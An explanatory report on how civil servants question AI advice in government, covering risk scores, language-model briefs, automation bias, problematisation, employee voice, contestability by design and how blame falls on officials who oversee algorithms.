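# AI literacy among civil servants and the conditions for challenging algorithmic advice in government

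## How AI advises officials, and how officials can question it

Civil servants in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them decide cases and write policy. A benefits agency may use it to rank claims by how likely they are to contain an error. A ministry may summarise thousands of replies to a public consultation with a language model, a system that generates text from patterns in large amounts of earlier text. An AI system's output, whether a score, recommendation, summary or draft, is AI advice whenever an official uses it to make a decision or write policy. The official who signs the letter or submission usually remains responsible for the result, and the department relies on that official to notice when the advice is wrong.

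Human oversight usually means giving a person the job of checking an AI system and the ability to correct or stop it. Whether it works depends partly on what the person knows and how far the organisation lets them act on it.

### From risk scores to agents

This advice comes from three kinds of AI, which Medaglia (2025) distinguishes in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*. Traditional AI classifies, recommends or predicts from past data, generative AI produces text and other media, and agentic AI plans and acts over several steps.

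A risk score comes from traditional AI. Its developers start with past cases whose outcomes the agency knows, such as claims that turned out to include an overpayment. They use these cases to train a model that identifies which recorded features (household type, changes in income, missed appointments) tended to go with that outcome, and converts the same features of a new claim into a number. The agency picks a threshold, and cases above it go to an investigator. The French family allowance fund, CNAF, used such a score to look for overpayments and fraud. Medaglia reports that civil society groups challenged it as discriminatory because its criteria assign higher risk to people with disabilities, single mothers and others on low incomes.

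The score looks more precise than it is. An 82 out of 100 may be a probability, or it may only mean that 82% of claims scored lower, and caseworkers often have to work out which because the screen doesn't show it. The score also depends on whom the agency investigated in the past. If investigators spent years checking single parents more than anyone else, the records will show more overpayments to single parents, and the model will rate them as higher risk.

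Some systems also recommend an action. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) describes job placement tools in Denmark that predict a person's risk of long-term unemployment and suggest programmes. The regional government of Valencia uses a system called SALER to flag irregularities in public procurement, and officials may interpret or override its alerts. Turning a prediction into an action requires a policy judgment about how many blameless people an agency will inconvenience to find one error, but the official using the system sees only the resulting recommendation, such as "suspend" or "inspect".

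Language models give officials a different kind of output, such as summaries, which an official can understand fully without knowing what they leave out. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a think tank, mentions two tools used in British government. Redbox summarises policy documents, and Consult groups consultation responses. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, reports that another tool, Justice Transcribe, summarised more than 150,000 probation meetings between October 2025 and February 2026.

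As AI agents take on more of the work, the official's role moves closer to simply approving the result. In its paper, the Institute for Government anticipated agents that would find material on benefits reform and use it to write the first draft of a submission, the document in which British officials advise a minister. By the time the official receives the draft, the agent has already chosen which sources to use and which to drop, and the draft may not show any of those choices.

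Approval can still require more than one check. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes an internal control office in a Brazilian health department where the responsible official reviews every AI-assisted document and the head of the unit then validates it. The office reported no AI-related problems over the period. This is weak evidence that the documents were accurate, because reviewers can't report errors they miss.

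### A caseworker and an analyst

Two invented officials will make the vocabulary easier to follow.

The caseworker is a frontline official in a benefits office, someone who decides individual cases (a "street-level bureaucrat" in the academic literature). She opens the claim of a single mother who works irregular shifts and sees a score of 82 out of 100 for risk of overpayment, with a recommendation to suspend payment and investigate. The claimant's income does vary from month to month, but the file shows that she reported every change on time.

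An analyst in a ministry asks an AI system why so few people claim a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, and receives a fluent four-page brief. The brief puts take-up at 55% of those entitled, attributes the gap to lack of awareness and recommends an advertising campaign.

What either official can do about the advice depends on their discretion, the room they have, by law or in practice, to decide on their own judgment. Goldsmith and Yang trace the idea to Kenneth Culp Davis, who in 1969 described an official's freedom to choose among courses of action and inaction, and to Michael Lipsky, whose 1980 book showed how much frontline officials rely on that freedom when rules are vague or contradictory. A caseworker has discretion if the law states that the agency "may" suspend a payment, but very little if her instructions require suspension above a score of 80. Goldsmith and Yang argue that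 AI moves discretion between levels of an organisation more than it adds or removes it. In this example, whoever set the threshold at 80 made a choice about thousands of claims at once.

### The vocabulary of questioning

AI literacy means the knowledge and skills needed to use an AI system, judge its output and understand its limits and effects. Academic definitions are similar. Long and Magerko's, cited in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), covers evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool. Ng and colleagues add creating with AI and attending to its ethics. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) paraphrases the legal definition in the EU's AI Act as the skills, knowledge and understanding required to deploy and scrutinise AI responsibly. Governments have also written competence frameworks for their staff.

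For the caseworker, literacy includes knowing that the score of 82 comes from comparing this claim with past claims and doesn't establish anything about this claimant. For the analyst, it includes knowing that a language model can produce a convincing reference to a report that does not exist, and that the wording of his question shaped the answer. Officials can be literate by any of these definitions and still lack the authority to act on their judgment.

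Problematisation means questioning how an output frames the problem, as well as whether its facts or predictions are right. The analyst's brief attributes low take-up to pensioners' lack of awareness. A senior British official, speaking to Bowie under a false name, argued that government budgets have always quietly relied on many people not claiming what they are entitled to. One official's opinion does not establish why pensioners fail to claim, but it shows that "lack of awareness" was a choice of framing. A different brief might have covered the length of the form, or whether the ministry could afford a successful campaign. The analyst could verify every figure in the brief without considering either issue. The Institute for Government warns that a draft can also implicitly rank some political principles above others, and an official who misses this may give advice that conflicts with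 the minister's views.

Contestation means stating an objection to AI advice, or to the system behind it, in a way that requires someone to deal with it. An analyst contests an AI-drafted brief if he sends it back with a note that it ignores the application process, and the team that commissioned it must reply. Complaining to a colleague or quietly rewriting the brief isn't contestation, even if rewriting it gives the minister a better document.

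An override is a decision in a single case that departs from the AI advice, as when the caseworker keeps the payment going. Escalation is passing an objection to someone with the power to change the decision, the system or its use, as when she reports to the head of the benefits service that the score appears to penalise irregular shifts. An official can override without contesting anything, in which case the claimant is paid but the system still scores the next shift worker the same way.

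The remaining terms describe errors. Automation bias is deferring to an automated system despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. The caseworker shows it if she suspends the payment without opening the file, or if she opens it, sees the reported changes and suspends the payment anyway. Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or prior belief. For example, she might suspect single mothers of hiding income, and so accept a score of 82 that she would have questioned for a married man with the same pay record. She does question advice, but unevenly, and a count of her overrides would not reveal that.

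Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. The caseworker overrelies if she stops a correct payment because the system flagged it, and underrelies if she approves a claim that the system had correctly flagged. Both terms depend on whether the advice was right, whereas automation bias depends on how the official reached the decision, so a caseworker who follows the score without ever opening a file shows automation bias even when the score is right.

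### Four acts that pass for one

Official guidance that tells staff to "challenge" AI can mean at least four things, and they make different demands.

| Act | In the examples | Knowledge it takes | Authority it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a figure | The analyst finds that take-up is 65%, not 55% | The subject, and where reliable statistics are | His own |
| Rejecting a recommendation | The caseworker keeps paying the claimant | The file, the law on suspension, roughly what the score measures | Discretion over the case |
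| Disputing the framing | The analyst argues that the brief should examine the claim form | Rival explanations, the history of the policy, the minister's aims | Standing to reopen the question with whoever commissioned the brief |
| Asking for withdrawal | The caseworker asks the agency to stop using the score | Error rates over many cases, and how they differ between groups | She can only ask; the agency's leadership decides |

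Being good at one of these does little to prepare someone for another. The caseworker knows more about her claimant than any data scientist does, but she cannot tell from her own caseload whether the score is wrong for shift workers in general or was wrong only once. The data scientist could find out but has no power over the claim. The French dispute was about the criteria themselves, so making individual decisions carefully would not have settled it.

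Overrides also can't support a case for withdrawing a system unless someone records the reasons for them. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar of subsidy allocation in the Netherlands, in which the computer system logged social workers' decisions but not how much discretion had gone into them. An agency with a log like that can count departures from the advice without learning what was wrong with it. A request to withdraw a system is also more likely to embarrass other people than a corrected figure is, because it implies that decisions already made may be unsound. The Dutch and Australian benefits scandals showed the harm that ignoring such objections can do.

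### How reliable the advice is in late 2026

No single measure of accuracy applies to all AI advice. The accuracy of a risk score depends on the agency, its data and its threshold, and cannot be inferred from tests of language models. Language models perform unevenly in public tests. The leading models outperform many people on many tasks, including very difficult ones, but still fail in ways that a competent junior official would not. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentator's review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

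The most useful evidence for officials concerns what a model does when it lacks a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and its fields include law, health and business. A model may decline to answer. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as

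incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore covers only questions the model did not answer correctly. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to those questions instead of declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives the rate as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives higher rates for OpenAI's November release, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, even though Astra had gained five points on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability. Officials may therefore have to reassess how far to trust a tool after an update.

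The 11% and 59% rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so an 11% rate on the remaining 42% comes to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, with about 37 declined or answered only in part. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test on accuracy, with 79% correct. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable therefore answered more questions correctly, but a smaller share of its full answers were right, roughly 87% compared with 93% for Carbon.

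These ratios do not apply directly to a policy brief, because the test measures recall and the firm removed questions that had become too easy, while a tool such as Redbox works from documents that the official uploads. But in a brief, too, a wrong statement can sound as confident as a correct one. The Institute for Government suggests that checking a model's work is like checking another official's. The mechanics are similar, but a colleague who is unsure of a number can usually say so, while a model with a high hallucination rate often gives no sign that a number may be wrong.

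Accepting all of a system's advice is unsafe, and so is rejecting all of it, as the caseworker's score shows. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims contain an overpayment, and that the system flags 100 claims, of which 30 contain one. If she accepts every flag, she suspends payments to 70 households that were being paid correctly. If she ignores every flag, she misses 30 of the 50 overpayments, some of which will grow into debts that the claimants must later repay. The system is wrong about most of the claims it flags, yet a flagged claim is six times as likely as the average claim to contain an overpayment. General trust or distrust of the system doesn't help her judge a particular claim. To tell the 30 from the 70, in practice she needs time, access to the records and knowledge of how people's earnings change.

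The analyst has a similar difficulty. If he throws the brief away, he must spend hours assembling its many true statements himself, but if he keeps it, he must find the false ones. The Institute for Government points out that detecting plausible errors takes knowledge of the subject. Policy officials have traditionally built up that knowledge by gathering and summarising evidence themselves, work they now hand to the model. The Institute's most cautious remedy is to reserve some of these basic tasks for junior officials, accepting that the work will take longer.

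## Theories of how knowledge leads to objection, and objection to change

Knowing the subject helps an official find an error that looks plausible in a letter or submission, but correcting it takes five steps. The official notices the error, judges that it matters, says so, and reaches someone with power over the decision or the system, and that person acts.

Suppose the caseworker notices that claimants on irregular shifts keep getting high risk scores. She judges that this matters because her office suspends payments based on those scores. She tells her team leader, who tells the unit that runs the model. A statistician there tests the score on past claims from shift workers, finds that the caseworker is right, and has the authority to change it. The caseworker can override a score at her own discretion, but fixing the scoring takes all five steps.

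The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials notice half of the faults in AI advice, consider 80% of the faults they notice worth raising, and raise half of those. Half of their objections reach someone with the power to act, who acts on half of them. The agency then corrects five faults in every hundred (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05). A course that led officials to notice every fault and consider every one worth raising would increase that to 12.5 in a hundred, because the remaining losses occur after an official has understood the fault.

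| Step | What AI literacy adds | What the organisation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Knowing what the tool measures and how it tends to fail | Time, the case file, warnings about doubtful outputs |
| Judging that it matters | A sense of whether a fault is likely to recur | Error rates over many cases, news of how past cases turned out |
| Saying so | Words and evidence for the objection | A manager who wants to hear it, and no penalty for speaking |
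| Reaching someone with power | Knowing that a threshold or a supplier's setting is to blame | A route to whoever controls it |
| Acting | Little, unless the person with power is literate too | Authority, money, a contract that allows changes |

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends assessing a person's part in an automated decision by their authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A course can teach competence, but the employer grants authority and largely determines how much time and independence an official has.

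Whether a caseworker even notices a wrong output depends partly on the employer. People who use such systems often cannot check an output independently, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, two researchers at Delft University of Technology, propose that designers supply "defeaters", pieces of information that give the user a reason to doubt it. One kind shows that the system is unreliable in this sort of case, such as a note on the caseworker's screen that the model was trained on data from very few shift workers. The other kind is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as payroll data that match what the claimant reported. Without either, even a well-trained caseworker may have no reason to doubt the output.

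How an agency responds to objections also affects whether staff look for faults. A caseworker whose last three reports got no answer has less reason to look for another fault, so an agency that ignores objections may end up with staff who seem not to notice any.

### Bacchi's questions, applied to the analyst's brief

Carol Bacchi, an Australian political scientist, developed the best-known method for questioning a framing, which she calls "What's the Problem Represented to Be?" She starts from the premise that every proposal contains an account of the problem, which a reader can infer from what is proposed. If a government offers women training courses to get more of them into senior jobs, it has treated women's lack of training as the problem, even if it blames employers in its speeches.

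Her 2009 book *Analysing Policy* sets out six questions, paraphrased below and applied to the brief in which the analyst blamed low take-up on lack of awareness and recommended advertising.

1. *What problem does the proposal imply?* Advertising gives people information, so the problem must be pensioners who lack it. The analyst can get this from the recommendation alone, without reading the brief's own diagnosis.
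2. *What assumptions lie underneath?* The brief assumes that people who know about a benefit will claim it, and that claiming is the pensioner's job. If the government could work out entitlement from tax and pension records and simply pay, awareness would matter much less.
3. *How did this account come about?* With a colleague's draft, the analyst could ask. With a language model he can check which documents it retrieved and reread his own question, but he cannot trace how the training text shaped the answer. He had asked why so few people claim, which already points towards the people and away from the ministry.
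4. *What does the account leave out, and could one see the matter differently?* Besides the claim form and the budget, it leaves out the shame some people feel about claiming and the fear of having to repay money later.
5. *What effects does the account have?* Once the advertisements have run, pensioners who still don't claim look as if they have chosen not to. The form stays as it is.
6. *How has the account spread, and how could someone dispute it?* If the press office and the finance team use the same tool, "lack of awareness" may turn up in three documents and look like three independent findings. The analyst could propose a trial in which one region gets the advertisements and another gets a shorter form.

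Bacchi adds that analysts should put the same questions to their own accounts. If our analyst is convinced that the form is to blame, he has also framed the problem, perhaps because his previous job was designing forms.

The method produces alternative explanations but does not show which is true. Lack of awareness may be the main reason for low take-up, and an official who answered all six questions and then rejected the brief without evidence would be relying on it too little. This is why the regional trial is valuable. Except for the third, the questions require more knowledge of pensions than of AI.

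People working on AI projects have applied problematisation to their own work. In *'Thinking problematically' as a resource for AI design in politicised contexts*, Cohn, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2021) looked back on three difficult moments in a Danish project to design AI for public services. They found that political optimism about AI and the push for "readiness" had shaped which problems the team thought AI should solve. Because the paper reflects on their own experience, it shows that the approach can change how a team sees its task, but not that the resulting service was any better.

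### Voice, and why employees stay silent

Suppose the analyst now has a good objection. Economists and organisational psychologists have studied for decades whether people in his position speak up, though mostly not in relation to AI.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can try to change it from within, which he called voice. Voice takes effort and can use up goodwill, so people use it when they think it has a chance of working. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives them more time to try voice.

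An official can exit without resigning, as when an analyst stops using a drafting tool and writes his own briefs. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that the organization then stops hearing the most useful complaints. If the most careful analysts quietly abandon the tool, their ministers get better briefs, but the tool's managers see steady use by everyone else and hardly any complaints.

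He also saw that an organisation can welcome dissent and still neutralise it. His example was the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War, where officials with doubts became recognised as in-house sceptics. Colleagues learned to predict their objections and could then discount them. A ministry that appoints one person to "challenge the AI" at every meeting runs the same risk.

Later research examined people who neither leave nor speak up. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can become habitual across a whole organisation. Managers who dislike bad news, or who assume that staff complain out of self-interest, lead employees to conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. In 2003 they and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior.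 The most common reason was fear of getting a bad reputation. Amy Edmondson calls the opposite condition psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss.

A good boss may not be enough to get people to speak up, though. James Detert and Edmondson found in 2011 that people carry unspoken rules about speaking up from one job to the next, such as never to embarrass a superior in public or raise a problem without solid data. The rule about data seems especially hard to follow when questioning AI advice. The caseworker has seen six odd scores, but the unit whose model she wants to question holds the figures she would need to turn them into solid data.

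None of this research tested objections to AI, and most of it comes from ordinary workplaces, often private companies. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a parallel from outside employment, a survey of social media users by Sarah Myers West in which 245 had chosen not to appeal against a platform's decision. Some did not know how, and others did not think they would get a response. AI literacy could make an official more or less likely to object. It gives her better arguments, which makes speaking up easier, but it may also teach her that a supplier controls the model and that nobody in her department can change it.

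### Contestability by design

If people stay silent because they expect no answer, an agency can design the system so that objections get one. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, called this contestability by design, and was concerned with the people a system makes decisions about. European data protection law gives them a right to human intervention in some cases, but they may lack the information to use it, and the person who intervenes may add new biases. He proposed treating the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

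Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the literature that followed and drew from it five features of a contestable system:

- safeguards that limit what the system can do alone, such as a second system that checks the first and sends disagreements to a person
- controls for correcting or overriding an output
- explanations, including a justification of why the decision counts as a good one
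- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders examine the system as a whole

They add six practices for the organisation that builds and runs the system. It should assess likely harms before building anything, and argue with the people affected about how data and models will represent them. It should also check quality before and after launch, teach users what the system can and cannot do, and give outside bodies a supervisory role. Only one of the eleven items is mainly about education, and the rest require action from engineers, managers or regulators.

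The most important point for officials is that a human check may fail if the reviewer has only the information the AI system supplied, or lacks the authority to change the decision. Alfrink and colleagues take this point from earlier authors, and add that the organisation must be set up to receive and answer disputes. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, goes further, arguing that contesting a decision requires more than human intervention or general opposition to the outcome. As Alfrink and colleagues explain this view, a person contests a decision by giving arguments about the case at hand, and someone has to reply to them. Counting clicks on a "disagree" button would therefore not be enough.

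Amsterdam's parking enforcement has some of these features. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how cars with cameras read number plates and check them against a national register. If nobody has paid, an inspector checks four photographs for exceptions, such as a driver unloading goods. An inspector who is unsure sends a colleague on a scooter to look at the street. Drivers have six weeks to appeal on a website that shows them the photographs. The scooter visit is the best part of this arrangement because it brings in evidence the system did not have.

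However, an appeal against a parking fine is a poor way to dispute whether the city should scan its streets at all. Handling cases one at a time can also hide patterns. If four caseworkers each object to a different shift worker's score, and a different reviewer handles each objection, each reviewer may conclude that the problem is a one-off. Alfrink and colleagues recommend letting people contest decisions as a group, for the related reason that harm often depends on group membership.

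This literature still consists mostly of design proposals. The 2023 paper, for which the team also interviewed civil servants, states that nobody had validated the framework. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that practitioners had evaluated little of what researchers know about contestable AI.

### A thousand outputs

A hypothetical example shows why the reviewer matters so much. An AI system makes 1,000 recommendations to pay or suspend, and 100 of them are wrong. An official flags 60 of the wrong ones (valid flags) and 90 of the 900 right ones (invalid flags). She is quite good at this, since 40% of the recommendations she flags are wrong, compared with 10% of all recommendations.

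| What happens to a flag | Wrong outputs put right | Right outputs made wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Every flag reverses the output | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| A reviewer checks every flag, upholding 90% of valid and 10% of invalid ones | 54 | 9 | 55 |
| The same reviewer checks half the flags, chosen at random | 27 | 4.5 | 77.5 |

Her objections do more harm than good if nobody reviews them, even though she catches most of the system's mistakes. The system's correct outputs outnumber its wrong ones nine to one, so even a fairly low rate of false alarms produces more invalid flags than valid ones. The same flags cut errors by almost half when a good reviewer checks them.

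In general,

errors = 100 − *c* × (60*u* − 90*v*),

where *c* is the share of flags that somebody reviews, *u* the share of valid flags the reviewer upholds and *v* the share of invalid flags the reviewer upholds. Objecting helps only if 60*u* is greater than 90*v*. For a reviewer who is equally accurate on both kinds of flag, the break-even point is 60% accuracy. A reviewer who tossed a coin would leave 115 errors.

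Now suppose the agency can review only half the flags and has money for one improvement. Training that raises the official's valid flags from 60 to 80, without adding invalid ones, would cut errors from 77.5 to 68.5. Reviewing all of the original flags would cut them to 55. Training could even increase errors if a course on AI's failings made the official more suspicious but no better at spotting mistakes. She might then raise 180 invalid flags along with the same 60 valid ones. Reviewers who could still handle only 75 flags would leave about 89 errors, because they would spend most of their time on invalid flags.

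Selecting flags at random also wastes reviews. If officials gave reasons good enough for reviewers to pick out all 60 valid flags and only 15 invalid ones, 75 reviews would leave 47.5 errors, fewer than reviewing everything would leave. So the most valuable thing literacy can teach may be how to write an objection that lets a busy reviewer judge whether to review it.

These results rest on the assumption that every output is either right or wrong, and that reversing a wrong one makes it right. This holds for "pay or suspend" but not for a policy brief, where rejecting one framing leaves many others. A second assumption is that all errors count equally, although stopping a pensioner's rent money is worse than overpaying someone by a small amount. The results also depend on unreviewed flags changing nothing, reviewers staying accurate when they are busy, and officials flagging at the same rate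 even when nobody answers. The 90% figure is generous too, since the reviewer is also a person checking a machine. The most realistic worry is reviewers' capacity. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, discusses submissions that called for human review of algorithmic decisions and warns that this review could be too much work for a team of people.

### Whether oversight excuses bad systems

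Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that prescribe human oversight and concluded that most evidence contradicts their central assumption, that people can check an algorithm's output. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which Green argues is harder than making the prediction unaided.

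Green's larger complaint is that the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems they should have rejected. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's reassurance fails. He also cites Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

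Part of this argument would hold even if officials caught every error, because correcting a system's errors doesn't change its purpose. If the purpose is unjust, Green argues, good checking makes the system harder to oppose. He would require an agency to publish its case for using an algorithm at all, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and to get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. Where a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone.

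Green's argument is persuasive for the case he describes, in which one person judges one prediction as it appears (the row with 130 errors in the calculation above). His evidence bears less directly on objections that go to a competent reviewer or to the team that owns the model. He also leaves open how far training and design could improve oversight, and notes that asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice can help.

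Green's alternative also needs officials who object. Tests before launch will miss some faults, and he wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm, for instance by tracking overrides. He supports his claim about legitimation with telling cases, but he has no way to count the systems that governments would have refused without the reassurance of a human check. Some systems might have gone ahead with no check at all. His argument gives a strong reason not to treat the presence of a human as evidence that a system is safe, but no reason to remove the human, which Green doesn't propose.

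### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that oversight shifts blame down the hierarchy. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Early headlines blamed human error for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the operators had no direct gauge of the water level in one of the tanks, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a blocked pipe. When Air France Flight 447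 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Yet ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, a fault that Airbus already knew about and had begun to fix on other planes.

The caseworker could similarly be blamed for failing to check a wrong score she followed, or for ignoring the system if she overrode a correct one. Following the score is probably safer for her, because her colleagues would have done the same.

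Experiments with members of the public give this theory less support than one might expect. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Some respondents read that the judge had decided alone, and others that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised for or against probation. In the first study, with about 2,700 usable responses, blame rose by about 9% when the judge had followed the algorithm and 6% when the judge had gone against it. These small effects did not appear in a second study. Neither study found that following the algorithm reduced blame, or that going against it drew more blame than following it.

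Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. They assigned more responsibility when the body had developed the algorithm itself, so buying one from a supplier may protect a body from some of the blame.

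These findings weaken the claim that the public is easily misled, but they don't apply to caseworkers, who have far less control than judges and whose work isn't appraised by survey respondents. Whether officials stay silent depends on the blame they expect. Ozer and colleagues cite a school therapist who told a reporter that he would be unlikely to go against an AI system's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. If many officials reason like that, they will defer to the system regardless of what the public thinks.

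Elish acknowledges limits to her theory. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. By the time the public heard, months of inquiry had traced the fault to software, and the technicians had had no way of knowing about it. This implies that the more an official knew, or should have learned on a course, the easier it is to say that she should have caught the mistake. An agency that teaches AI literacy without giving staff the time or authority to object may mainly be protecting itself from blame.

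Two papers offer partial remedies. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) recommends considering whether a role demands too much of a person, or puts them in conflict, before blaming them for a failure. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technology for emergencies, suggests logs that record both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. With such a log, the caseworker could show that her screen had displayed the number 82 but nothing about shift work.

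### Literacy as an exercise of power

Green and Elish doubt that an informed official can do much in a badly designed system. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, question what officials and everyone else are learning. They argue that most literacy programmes train people as consumers, who learn to write good prompts, spot invented facts and follow the rules but never get to question the system's design. Lund and Teel draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that knowledge and power are inseparable, because whoever organises knowledge also decides which questions count as sensible. They also use the educator Paulo Freire's criticism of "banking" education, in which teachers deposit facts in passive students.

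They would keep practical skills and add two things. "Critical interrogation" means examining how a system came to frame a question as it did and what other framings it excluded, which is close to Bacchi's method. "Participatory governance" means learning how institutions regulate AI and taking part in that process, for example by responding to public consultations.

Their point about framing is a good one. If the analyst scored full marks on a test of finding invented references, his ministry still would not know whether he had noticed that the brief blamed pensioners. Their political explanation is weaker. They write that the omission of power reflects the interests of the institutions behind literacy curricula, which are typically the ones that build AI. But the four frameworks they examine come from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission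 with the OECD, none of which is a major AI developer.

Lund and Teel concede that ordinary competence has value and that their framework still needs testing. Their "counter-prompting" technique, in which a user asks the model for a dissenting view and then for the perspectives missing from its training data, also needs care. The dissenting view may give the analyst useful rival explanations, but the answer about training data is just more generated text, and the model may have no reliable information about what its developers left out.

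Civil servants are also less free than citizens to campaign against a system whose framing of poverty they dislike, because they work for an elected government and usually have to carry out policies they would not have chosen. The analyst can set out the rival explanations for low take-up, state which he finds most convincing and ask for more work on the brief, but the minister may read all of it and still choose the advertising campaign.

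## What civil servants are expected to know, and what surveys find

Lund and Teel criticise literacy programmes for training consumers who never get to question a system. Researchers' and public bodies' lists of skills partly support this criticism, because most include judging an output but few include telling anyone else that it is wrong.

### What the frameworks include

Long and Magerko published their much-cited definition of AI literacy in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made language models a common office tool. They wrote it for anyone who uses AI, at home or at work, and did not distinguish predictive models from those that generate text. Officials need to know different things about each, as the examples of the caseworker's score and the analyst's brief show.

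Annapureddy, Fornaroli and Gatica-Perez (2024), in *Generative AI Literacy*, set out to cover the generative kind. They searched five academic databases in December 2023 for that phrase and found six papers but no settled definition, so they drew on wider reading to list twelve competencies:

- knowing the basics of AI, how generative models work, and what the tools can and cannot do (three competencies)
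- using the tools, writing prompts, and programming or adapting a model (three)
- recognising AI-generated content and assessing a tool's output (two)
- knowing the context, the ethics and the law (three)
- continuing to learn as the technology changes (one)

Of the twelve competencies that Annapureddy and colleagues list, assessing output comes closest to the analyst's job. It means checking a text against trusted sources and keeping only what is useful. Their example is someone who uses a language model to write an essay and then checks its facts. None of the twelve covers reporting a fault, which the caseworker would need to do if she found one in a score that her colleagues also use. Annapureddy and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits they attach to each competency are mostly speculative.

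The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has a framework of 56 competences written for public managers, of which 25 are technical, 16 managerial and 15 about policy, law and ethics. Medaglia, Mikalef and Tangi (2024), in *Competences and governance practices for artificial intelligence in the public sector*, compiled it from 48 documents, a workshop with 40 participants and 19 interviews in seven public bodies. Several of the competences would help an official challenge a system, such as assessing the quality of its data, understanding cause and effect, and knowing that someone must keep monitoring a model after its release. One interviewee wanted officials to be able to look "into the motor of the car" and see where a model can go wrong.

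Two other items in the framework could discourage civil servants from challenging algorithmic advice. The first is a "positive attitude towards AI". Medaglia and colleagues leave users free to adapt the framework, but suggest that employers could use it in recruitment, evaluation and reward systems. A manager with good reasons to distrust a risk score might then be rated lower for saying so.

The second is "AI-compatible policy formulation", the ability to put a policy question in a form that AI techniques can answer. This skill is useful but can narrow the question. A model can more easily estimate which pensioners have not heard of a benefit than whether pensioners should have to claim it. An analyst who learned only to write questions that AI can answer might never ask Bacchi's question.

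The OECD's January 2026 policy brief, *Building an AI‑ready public workforce*, divides staff into three groups. General employees need to know what AI can do, its risks and the basics of data protection, and they need critical thinking and independent judgement. Leaders need a strategic understanding of AI and its governance, and digital and data professionals need the technical skills to build and maintain systems. The caseworker and the analyst both count as general employees, even though they need to check very different things. The brief does not cover what either should do if their independent judgement leads them to doubt an output.

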